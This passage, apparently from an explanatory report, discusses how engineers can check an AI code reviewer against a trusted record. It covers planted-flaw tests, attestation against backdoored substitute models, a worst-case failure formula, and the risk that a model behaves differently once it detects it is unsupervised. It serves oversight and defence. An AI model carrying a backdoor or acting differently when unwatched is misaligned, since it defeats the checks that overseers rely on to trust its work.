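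*Q-TRACE* therefore combines fixed and moving references, and the software team can do the same. If only the comparison with the original record raises an alarm, the reviewer has probably changed slowly, for good or bad reasons. To find out which, the engineer can set aside some code changes with known flaws during the supervised month and give them to the reviewer again every few months. Harder work can't explain a worse result on the same tasks. If the reviewer keeps notes between tasks, it should take these tests without its notes, which might contain the answers.

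### A replacement that resembles the original

A substitute can get a low drift score because it behaves like the original in the situations the evaluator measures. In a long conversation, it may also pick up the original's style. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, for example, if a compromised agent had replaced the clean one before 2026, an evaluator might have seen accuracy rise from 87.5% to 89.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce in 1,000 tasks.

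Such a replacement may not involve the original developer. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that other people quickly release compressed copies of published models, and that many users run these copies. Anyone who makes such a copy could add a backdoor to it.

The evaluator therefore needs to check which model is running as well as how it behaves. Remote attestation can detect a substitute model even if its answers are identical to the original's. But compressing a model changes its file, so even a legitimately compressed copy won't match the developer's hash of the original. The evaluator has to either compress the original and record the new hash, or get a signed hash of the compressed copy from someone it trusts.

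Even if the replacement does routine reviews equally well, the engineer should repeat the tests with planted flaws, because the earlier results are evidence about the old model.

### How far similarity supports trust

The same reasoning applies to a collaborator that nobody has replaced. If its behaviour is similar to a trusted record, the evaluator can use the old evidence to judge its present behaviour, but only in situations where that evidence was collected.

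A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let u be the share of future work in situations that nobody has tested. In the tested situations, let f be the highest failure rate compatible with the trusted record, and d the share of outcomes that have changed since. In the worst case, every change is for the worse and the collaborator fails at everything untested:

worst-case failure rate = (1 − u) × (f + d) + u

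If f is 3%, d is 2% and 5% of the work is untested, the worst case is 9.8%. Reducing the drift to zero would lower it only to 7.9%, while testing the remaining work to the same standard would lower it to 5%. The reviewer may well perform the same in the untested situations, but we can't infer that from a low drift score.

The untested share may also contain the most dangerous work. Pallakonda and colleagues similarly point out that benchmark scores and reputation give no information about behaviour under conditions the user never tests. The code reviewer's team should therefore vary the conditions that could matter, such as the date, the contributor and the agent's permissions.

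Supervision is one of those conditions. The engineer checked every review in the trusted month, so the record contains no unsupervised work. If the reviewer can tell when someone is checking, its later similarity to that record is weak evidence about how it behaves alone. The engineer can reduce this gap by letting the reviewer work with no sign of supervision, holding its changes back from release, and checking a random sample afterwards.
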